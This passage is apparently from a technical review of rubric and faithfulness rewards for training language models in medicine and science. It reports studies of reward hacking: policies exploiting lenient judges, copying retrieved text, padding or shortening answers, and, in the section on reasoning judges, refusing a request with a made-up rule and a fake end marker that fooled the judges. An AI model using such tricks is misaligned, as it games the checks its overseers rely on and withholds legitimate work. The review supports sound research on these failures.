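| Rubric written by a model without reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with reference | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the score of the policy it trained. Giving it a rubric instead added 8.1 points when the rubric was written without a reference and 12.0 when it was written from one. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubrics significantly outperformed the judge with a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. What appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9 here and 37.2 in the test of rubric design, so a gap of about one point, such as the one between the physicians' rubrics and the model's best ones, is weak evidence of a real difference.

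The 3.9-point gap between model rubrics written with and without references is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that much of the expert knowledge taken out of the reward came back through the rubric. The judge no longer used the clinicians' answer directly, but it used a checklist that another model had written from that answer. A stronger rubric-writing model can partly make up for a missing reference. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2, compared with 31.1 to 32.7 for rubrics from Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

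Expert answers were far less useful as text for the model to copy. Supervised training on them gave the lowest score in the table. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B the same way, its score on the hardest HealthBench conversations fell from 19.9 to almost zero. A rubric made from the same knowledge lets the policy find its own wording and reasoning.

### Criteria taken from published papers

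If experts are too scarce to write rubrics or reference answers, their published work may contain enough information to build rubrics. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this idea to train models that write research plans. Carrying out thousands of plans to see which work would be slow and expensive, and in medicine it could be unethical.

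The training data came from published papers. For up to three ideas in each paper, the language model Llama 4 Maverick described the problem the researchers had faced, wrote 15 criteria for a good plan and summarized the paper's solution. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cut each list to ten criteria and chose the best example from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and separate collections from medicine and from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

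The policy, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal and wrote eight plans. The evaluator, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the criteria and the summarized solution. For each criterion, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing too much. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty of 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words. Without the limit, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to cover more criteria.

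Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Each goal went to three experts, who each spent 45 minutes on it, for a total of 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% (±5.3 points) of comparisons. When all three experts on a goal agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for two. The trained model's plans had an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

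The experts thought the new plans met the requirements better and would lead to better results, but preferred the trained model only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The plans had become more complicated, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the evaluator's poor judgement of cost and effort. They used the policy from step 100, because after about step 120 a stronger outside judge no longer confirmed the rising scores.

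The evidence for medical plans is weaker because only language models compared them. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's plans 61% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%, but Claude 4 Sonnet only 29%. Claude's result may deserve less weight because its preferences on the machine-learning plans agreed with the experts' barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5).

Even the best models applied the criteria very differently from the experts. On the trained model's plans, the majority vote of these three judges accepted only 35% of the criteria that experts considered met, but rejected 97% of those they considered unmet. This gives a J of 0.32, and nearly all of the error comes from false negatives. Part of the gap arises because the experts were generally lenient and accepted criteria that a plan addressed imperfectly.

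### How an evaluator no stronger than the policy can help

A copy of the policy can provide some signal as an evaluator, even though it has no more knowledge than the policy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as the average quality of the answer a model picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single answer. If the gap is positive, the model can learn from its own choices. The gap may be close to zero in a field where the model's knowledge is poor.

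A rubric widens the gap by giving the evaluator information that the policy lacks. Goel and colleagues' policy had to work out what a good plan needs, while the evaluator was given criteria from a paper whose researchers had already worked that out. Thinking of the right control experiment takes research experience, but an evaluator with the criteria can check for it by reading the plan carefully. *Graders should cheat* (2025) found a similar benefit outside training. On a set of difficult prompts, model judges given this kind of extra information came closer to the average human rating than individual human graders did.

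Goel and colleagues tested how much the evaluator's information mattered by training a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, and having Claude 4 Sonnet grade the results. The share of criteria met rose from 12.0% to 29.7% with the full method, but only to 20.9% when the evaluator had the general guidelines without the criteria from the paper. The evaluator's size seemed to matter less. With an earlier version of the method, Qwen3-4B reached 21.7% with a copy of itself as the evaluator, and 23.3% with the 30-billion-parameter model as the evaluator and twice as many training steps.

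Ye and colleagues found a larger effect in medicine. During training, Qwen3-32B graded its own answers to 4,000 HealthBench conversations against the physicians' criteria. On 1,000 harder conversations, graded by GPT-4.1, its score rose from 14.7 to 44.6 with a frozen copy as evaluator, and to 50.0 when the evaluator changed along with the policy. GPT-5 scored 46.2. The answers also became longer and less clear, so their overall quality probably improved less than the score did.

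The policy receives the information only as a score, which limits what it can learn. If the policy meets a criterion in 2% of its answers, only about 15% of groups of eight answers will contain one that meets it. In the other groups, the criterion has no effect on the advantages. A fact that the policy never writes down cannot earn a reward, however clearly the rubric states it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their training may mostly draw out abilities the model already had.

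The rubric also helps only with what its writer thought of, and the evaluator has to judge everything else from its own knowledge. This may explain why feasibility got worse in the research plans, since the guideline on cost was the same for every goal and gave the evaluator no facts about what a particular experiment would cost.

### Who writes the rubric

Rubrics written by experts need the most labour. HealthBench has about eleven criteria per conversation, so Ye and colleagues' training set contains roughly 44,000 criteria. But the physicians wrote them only once, and no expert has to read the policy's answers, however many it produces.

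Experts can save time by adapting an existing rubric. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. A language model drafted the changes and cited Japanese sources, and a physician accepted, edited or rejected each one. The physicians rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, and two other physicians approved 93.6% of the results without comment. Translation alone would have left errors, such as foreign emergency numbers. On the changed criteria, switching from the translated to the adapted version reversed 17.7% of a judge's verdicts, compared with 7.3% when the judge simply graded again.

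Experts may not need to write criteria for every question either. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 13 general criteria drawn from HealthBench's rubrics, adding one every 50 steps, while a frozen copy of the model compared pairs of answers. The HealthBench score improved by 14.6%, slightly more than the 13.5% from training with rubrics specific to each conversation. Gunjal and colleagues had poor results with general criteria, but they used four broad ones, such as being correct and concise, with no medical content. The 13 criteria may also have had an advantage on HealthBench because they came from its rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also turned physicians' rubrics into reusable criteria and found them an effective substitute in training.

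Rubrics taken from existing documents need no new labels for training. Goel and colleagues used experts only at the end, to check the results. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan, so the other 16% could train the policy to meet unimportant requirements. Some criteria also reflect the solution one team chose. One goal asks for a way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools, and its rubric requires a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn. A good plan that used a different method would fail that criterion. Taking rubrics from documents also depends on a large, reliable literature, which a low-resource field may not have. Making rubrics from reference answers, as Gunjal and colleagues did, requires someone to have written or checked those answers first.

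A model can also write the rubric from the question alone, with no human labels. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, this still improved the result from 23.9 with a single overall score to 32.0, so part of a rubric's benefit comes from its structure. But *RubricRAG* (2026) found that such rubrics lacked much of the detailed clinical content in those written by people. The model's rubrics were more like the human ones when it first saw human rubrics for related questions. Some expert labels are also needed to check whether the rubrics work. Gunjal and colleagues could measure the loss from leaving out reference answers only because physicians had already written rubrics for the test.

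## Medicine and science: the same training with a weak and a strong evaluator

A rubric specifies what a good answer contains, but the evaluator still has to decide whether each answer contains it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the evaluator does this badly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same policy on the same prompts and rubrics, once with a weak evaluator and once with a strong one, and had three leading models recheck the verdicts as training went on.

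### Two evaluators and a panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO in four runs, one with each of the two evaluators in each field. The medical runs used 12,519 prompts and the science runs used 19,806. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models, and the reward was the weighted share of the rubric that the evaluator marked as met.

The weak evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs much more to run. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked both evaluators but never supplied a reward. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each evaluator's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the panel's majority vote.

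| Evaluator | Field | Agreement with panel | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The paper calls the last two columns false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all the verdicts. The usual false positive rate is a share of only the criteria that an answer fails, so it is higher. The panel judged that the untrained policy met roughly 30% of the criteria. Assuming that share, GPT-4o-mini had a false positive rate of about 15% in medicine and 28% in science, and its J was about 0.6 in both fields. The J of GPT-OSS-120B was above 0.8.

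A good evaluator didn't have to be very large. GPT-OSS-20B, a sixth of the size, agreed with the panel on more than 90% of verdicts in both fields. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% in medicine, where 37% of its verdicts were wrong acceptances.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

When the training reward rises, the policy may have improved, or it may have found more of the evaluator's mistakes. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 steps and looked only at newly credited criteria, which the evaluator accepted now but had not accepted at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

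exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the evaluator newly accepts three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, and two of the three reject the third. A criterion counts as exploited only if the whole panel rejects it, so only the second counts and the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A majority rule would also count the third and raise the rate to 50%, so the published figures are conservative.

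With the weak evaluator, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the policy's newly earned credit was for criteria that no panel member thought it had met. With the strong evaluator, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Using a more capable policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-evaluator medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

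The trend is easier to interpret than the level, because an evaluator that makes random errors accepts slightly different criteria at each test, and some of these errors look like new credit even if the policy hasn't changed. The rate can also rise because correct new credit becomes rarer, without any increase in wrong credit. In the weak medical run, however, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 even though the training reward kept rising.

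HealthBench, with its physician-written rubrics, gave a similar picture. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Weak evaluator | Strong evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak evaluator peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but the figure calculated from its scores is 19%.) At its peak, the gain was about three quarters of the best gain achieved with the strong evaluator. A developer could not have used the training reward to decide when to stop, because it was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

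### What the evaluators got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the evaluator gave credit but no panel member did. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each mistake, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into three types. The medical criteria below are invented to illustrate each type.

In 36.0% of the cases, the evaluator accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, even though it was instructed to accept a criterion only if every part was met. For example, if the criterion is "Advises the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and to have a kidney function test," an answer that only advises stopping ibuprofen should fail, but the evaluator accepts it because half of the criterion is met.

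The evaluator sometimes gives credit for **unstated content**. For example, the criterion may be "Explains that the rash needs urgent care because it may be a sign of meningitis," and the answer may recommend urgent care without giving a reason. The evaluator can infer the reason, so it marks the criterion as met. Such cases made up 34.6%.

The remaining 29.4% of cases were loose matches. For example, the criterion requires a ferritin test, which measures stored iron, and the answer suggests a blood count to check for anaemia. The topic is right, but a blood count can be normal in someone whose iron is already running low.

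The weak evaluator made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both evaluators, in both fields and throughout training. These weaknesses were already in the evaluators, whereas Wang and colleagues added biases to their judge. A policy can exploit all three by mentioning many topics but taking a definite position on few. Splitting compound criteria into single ones might remove many mistakes of the first type with little effort, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try it.

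### A stopping signal that needs no panel

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They call their measure the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds the same answers without it:

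gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with the rubric

If the two averages are −1.1 and −0.7, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written after seeing it.

This works as a signal because answers written with the rubric score well with the panel and continue to do so during training. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and the score with the rubric stayed near 0.8 throughout the weak run. When training leads the policy to include what the rubric requires, its ordinary answers move towards this fixed target and the gap closes. Tricks that raise only the evaluator's score don't bring those answers any closer to the target, so the gap stays the same or widens.

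In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Longer answers alone don't explain this, because the gap stalled in the weak medical run, where answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, but kept closing in the strong one, where they grew to only 2.8 times.

The practical benefit was modest. Across the three sizes of medical policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best possible, while choosing by the training reward gave one between 0.45% and 1.81% below. The method also depends on a policy that can write a good answer when given the rubric, which may not be true in a field that the model's training barely covered. It also can't detect a bad rubric, because the target answers follow the rubric too.

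### When the rubric is the problem

The medical run with the strong evaluator looked healthy on every measure so far. Its exploitation rate was steady, its HealthBench score held up and its gap kept closing. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final policy with the untrained base model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not.

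The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal was probably not caused by a weak evaluator misreading the rubric. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
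| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly list things to include. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults or being correct. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

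Training improved the policy on the criteria that carried more weight. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria on things to include, up from 27.6%, while its score on the others slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As the policy met more of the criteria on things to include, it made more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of its claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria it met. Much of the damage therefore probably came from the policy making more claims, rather than less reliable ones.

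Evaluator error made the decline in quality worse. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak evaluator and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The decline with the strong evaluator was thus less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science. Even with the strong evaluator, the trained science policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its own base model.

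The decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. A likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew only 1.7 times longer. Mahmoud and colleagues instead link the smaller decline to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them, so they can't explain the difference in these ratings.

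### More penalties, or a different sum

If too little weight on faults causes the problem, more weight should help. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same base policy, rubric collection and instructions for judging without a rubric. GPT-5.4 preferred the policy from ordinary rubric training to the base model on only 3.1% of medical prompts. Raising the weights of the criteria about faults brought this to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and correct, brought it to 4.3%.

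Checking every sentence worked far better. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and had the evaluator decide which were both factually correct and useful for meeting some criterion. The share that passed is the answer's precision, P. The usual rubric score is its recall, R, and the simplest version of the new reward combines the two:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

The reward is 0.30 for a long answer that earns 60% of the rubric's weight with only 20% useful sentences, and 0.50 for a shorter one that scores 50% on both. In a judge's comparisons, a policy trained on this reward beat the base model on 68.0% of medical prompts. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195, and their rubric coverage was only about three points lower. Some gain was to be expected, because the judge was instructed to consider conciseness and factual correctness, which are close to what the reward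 measures. But the policy's win rate was higher, at 84.8%, when the judge had different instructions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline in answer quality to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. When points are added up, a policy that omits an emergency referral can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria. The paper measured how appropriate the answers were with physicians' criteria that were kept out of training. Training with the weighted sum lowered the score from 54.1 to 26.0. With identically worded training criteria, the trained policy scored 34.9 when credit required meeting every criterion in a related group, and 36.7 when the evaluator gave one overall score for the whole list. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a single score over the whole rubric trained better policies than the weighted formula.

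The way of adding up therefore matters, but changing it recovered less than two fifths of the loss. Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost nothing, with a score of 27.1. Ryu and colleagues succeeded with much shorter answers, perhaps because their reward penalizes only sentences that are wrong or contribute too little, whereas a length limit discourages useful and useless text alike.

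### Whether the panel is a good enough standard

Nearly all these results assume that the leading models judge correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel's members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

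By this test, the strong evaluator was as good as the panel checking it. The panel rejected 15 to 21% of the new credit in the strong medical run, but some of those rejections may have been the panel's mistakes. The results for GPT-4o-mini are more reliable, because it also did worse when compared with the experts. However, the experts had marked answers from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to score well, so nobody compared the panel with experts on the kind of answer that training produced.

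Requiring all three models to agree helps less than it would if their errors were independent. By Kohli's formula and his average correlation, three judges count as about 1.7 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of judges to check product data for online shops, found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Both training evaluators came from OpenAI, as did GPT-5.4 on the panel. If GPT-5.4 shared some of their errors, it would have accepted some of the exploited criteria, and the true exploitation rate would be higher than the published one.

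*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a panel, because a program could check every answer exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on scores from deliberately degraded checkers. In every repetition, training with a checker that was too lenient led to a lower true reward than training on exact scores, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, ran each setting only once.

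A more worrying result about GPT-OSS-120B comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which treated that model as the standard of true quality. The study trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the larger model's scores from 0 to 9, used those judges to train policies on general requests, and then had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses.

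When the small judges gave a score straight away, every policy eventually exploited them. The training scores approached the maximum while GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation. When the judges reasoned before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose along with the training scores, so the training appeared to succeed.

The answers showed that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to trick the models scoring it. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and said that the platform's rules forbade it. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern throughout the roughly 100 answers they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions several times to warn it about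 the trick. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, was also fooled. On a public test of creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5.

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B did not predict whether a policy trained with that judge would learn to fool GPT-OSS-120B. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, but only the policy trained with the smaller judge learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B. The reasoning judges had been trained to copy GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had not had this training fooled only their own judge. The copying may have passed on GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its standards. If so, a checking model that resembles the training evaluator offers little protection.

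It is unclear whether longer training would have produced anything similar in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policies' scores began to rise sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while the medical runs ended before step 500, although they used a higher learning rate. A refusal also does poorly on a rubric that requires specific facts. But when Liu and colleagues gave rubrics to a judge that scored immediately, the policies trained against it still exploited it.

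Gupta and Joshi list protecting the checking model as an open problem. In Liu and colleagues' case, people found the trick by reading about a hundred answers, which even a small project could do. But anyone can recognize a refused essay. The medical policies failed by adding plausible claims that were wrong or irrelevant, and finding those takes a reader who knows medicine.

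## Biomedical questions: rewarding faithfulness to retrieved papers

An evaluator model with too little medical knowledge to spot a false claim may still be able to check whether the claim appears in a published paper. Faithfulness scoring relies on this ability. Developers use it mostly with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The evaluator compares the answer with the passages, which requires careful reading but no reference answer. The method therefore seems well suited to fields with many papers and few available experts.

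### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The software library RAGAS provides a widely used faithfulness score. It works in two steps, which *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) sets out with the prompts for each. A language model first splits the answer into separate statements, then gives each one a yes-or-no verdict on whether the passages support it. The score is

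faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Suppose someone asks whether vitamin D prevents falls in older people, and the search returns this invented passage: "We followed 400 people over 70 for two years. Half took vitamin D daily. Falls were equally common in both groups." One model answers that vitamin D did not reduce falls but exercise would. The passage supports the first statement but never mentions exercise, so the answer scores 1/2. Another model only copies the first two sentences of the passage, and scores 2/2 without answering the question.

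The judge made no mistake in either case, so a more accurate judge would still give the copied sentences full marks. Judges can already be very good at this kind of reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Romanian answers statement by statement and agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, worked out how much a model gains by copying. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that the model copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. Then

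faithfulness = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In one collection of answers, human annotators found that 12.2% of the self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, a model that copies nothing scores 0.878, one that copies half its sentences scores 0.930, and one that copies everything scores 0.981. A model can therefore raise its score by about 0.10 by copying more, without improving the sentences it writes itself.

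### Supported answers can be wrong

Even an answer that addresses the question and is faithful to the retrieved passage can be wrong, because the search may have found the wrong passage. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a screening system for environmental law, notes that a report can count as faithful even if it cites a wrongly retrieved condition. In biomedical question answering, *BioMem* (2026) found that accuracy was 77 to 88% when the search returned a source containing the right answer and only 12 to 16% when it did not, though the questions in the second group may also be harder. The faithfulness score gives little warning of such failures. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 113 RAG set-ups and found no correlation between search quality and answer faithfulness (r = −0.01).

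An appropriate answer can also score badly. When the passages cover only part of a question, a good answer admits the gap, but RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. In a small test in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), RAGAS gave all 20 responses less than full marks, including five that a person had judged free of unsupported claims. Training a policy on this score would discourage it from admitting gaps.

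DeepEval defines faithfulness differently, looking for statements that contradict the passages, so an answer written with no passages has nothing to contradict. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers without retrieved text scored 0.978 on this measure, while answers based on retrieved text scored about 0.90.

### Training on word overlap

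Running a judge on every training answer takes a lot of compute. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies on word-overlap measures, which need less compute and stand in for the judges' criteria, instead of on rewards from the judges themselves. The experiments therefore test a common shortcut, and they are less certain evidence about training directly on a faithfulness judge.

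Word overlap is a cruder measure than a judge's verdict. "Vitamin D reduced falls" and "vitamin D never reduced falls" differ by one word and have opposite meanings. Overlap can fail even when a reference answer is available. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), two correct reference answers to the same question had an average overlap score of 0.28, barely above the 0.26 between a system's answers and the references.

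Nagori trained the policies with GRPO and a related algorithm, GDPO, and tested them on PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Answers that appeared only in copied text did not count. Accuracy was 0.51 before training, and policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21.

Picking one of the three options at random would score about 0.33. The trained policies scored lower, probably because they often stated no answer rather than because they had learned wrong ones. Nagori likewise reports that accuracy fell where copying replaced the answer.

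Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.74). With so few policies, the strength of this relationship is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. The 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to −0.29 if the policies are treated as independent.

Copying also appeared in three model families, on a general-knowledge test, and under every weighting Nagori tried that rewarded overlap between the answer and the passages. The policies copied in 100% of cases on papers published after the models' training data ended, so they were not just reciting memorized papers.

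### A penalty that increased copying

Nagori ran a two-by-two experiment to test a cleaning step and a format penalty of the kind developers use to discourage reward hacking. The four conditions were neither measure, each one alone, and both together. Nagori used the same six random seeds in every condition. A seed fixes the chance events in a training run, so matching the seeds makes it less likely that luck explains a difference between conditions.

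The format penalty raised the rate of word-for-word copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone, although it might have been expected to reduce copying.

The penalty was "saturating", meaning that it stops growing once it reaches a maximum, which may explain the result. If every answer in a GRPO group receives the maximum penalty, subtracting the group's average cancels it. The remaining differences in reward then come from word overlap, which is easiest to increase by copying. A penalty can also block one way of gaining reward and leave copying as the best remaining option.

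### Averages with missing scores

Nagori then found that RAGAS returned no faithfulness score for 28 to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. A score can be missing because the judge extracted no statements from the answer, which would make the formula divide by zero.

If the software leaves these answers out, the average describes only the rest. Suppose a developer tests 100 answers from each model, with invented scores:

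| Model | Answers scored | Reported average | Average if unscored answers count as 0 | Average if they count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trained | 65 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

The trained model's reported average faithfulness is 0.90, which is 0.10 above the untrained model's, but it covers only 65 of the 100 answers. If the other 35 deserve a score of zero, the average over all 100 is 65 × 0.90 / 100 ≈ 0.59. Without scores for those 35, the reported average isn't enough to tell whether the trained model is much worse than the untrained one or clearly better.

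*Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question-answering systems for businesses, leaves unscored answers out of its faithfulness averages and warns that the averages for different set-ups are therefore not directly comparable. The evaluation toolkit in *AuditKIT* (2026) instead treats an unreadable verdict as an error. Reporting the number of scored answers next to each average would be enough to show the problem in the table. In training, a developer also has to decide what reward to give an unscored answer, because leaving it out would let a policy avoid a low reward by writing text the judge cannot score.

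### Gaming that left accuracy intact

Some of Nagori's policies gamed the scores by repeating the question inside a marked section of the answer. This can raise a second RAGAS score, answer relevance, for which a language model generates questions that the answer would fit and compares them with the real one. They match more easily when the answer contains the real question. The repetition wastes the reader's time but doesn't replace the answer, and accuracy on PubMedQA did not fall.

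Copying also did less harm when the policy stated its answer first, because the response still contained the answer, followed by unnecessary copied text. A developer could not tell from a high copying rate alone whether the answer was missing.

### Training on the faithfulness score itself

Unlike Nagori, Pham and colleagues used a faithfulness checker's score as the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on general rather than biomedical questions and tested it on ASQA, a collection of questions with known short answers. "Exact match" in the table is the percentage of those known answers that appear in the model's response. Empty sentences are those the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

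| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Ordinary GRPO brought the faithfulness score close to its maximum while the share of known answers fell by 18 points, so Nagori's result doesn't depend on using a measure as crude as word overlap. Penalties again replaced one problem with another. A direct penalty on copying reduced copying, but the policy then refused almost two thirds of the questions and had the lowest exact-match score of all.

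Pham and colleagues' remedy gives credit only to sentences that are supported, self-written and not empty. It also compares sentences with one another instead of giving every sentence the advantage of its whole answer. Across 20 combinations of model and test collection, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the trained models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. Two judges of whole answers rated the results about equal to the untrained model's, so the method prevented the usual damage without making the answers better overall. It still does not test whether a supported sentence answers the question.

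In medicine, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, combined faithfulness with reference answers. The main part of their reward was

correctness × (1 + φ)

Correctness depends mostly on how well the answer matches a reference. The checker's score φ averages its verdicts on the answer's claims, weighted by its confidence in each one. A supported claim counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5. If the checker is 90% confident that one claim is supported and 60% confident that another is contradicted, the two cancel (0.9 − 1.5 × 0.6 = 0).

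The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with four checkers. One labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, so φ was almost always zero and the policy learned nothing from it. A checker based on GPT-4o-mini accepted 86.1% of claims, but the policy exploited it by writing very short answers, which contain few claims that can fail. When they blocked this, the policy stopped searching for evidence and later wrote in languages other than English, which the checker's instructions didn't cover. A small medical classifier accepted only 54.0% of claims and led to better answers.

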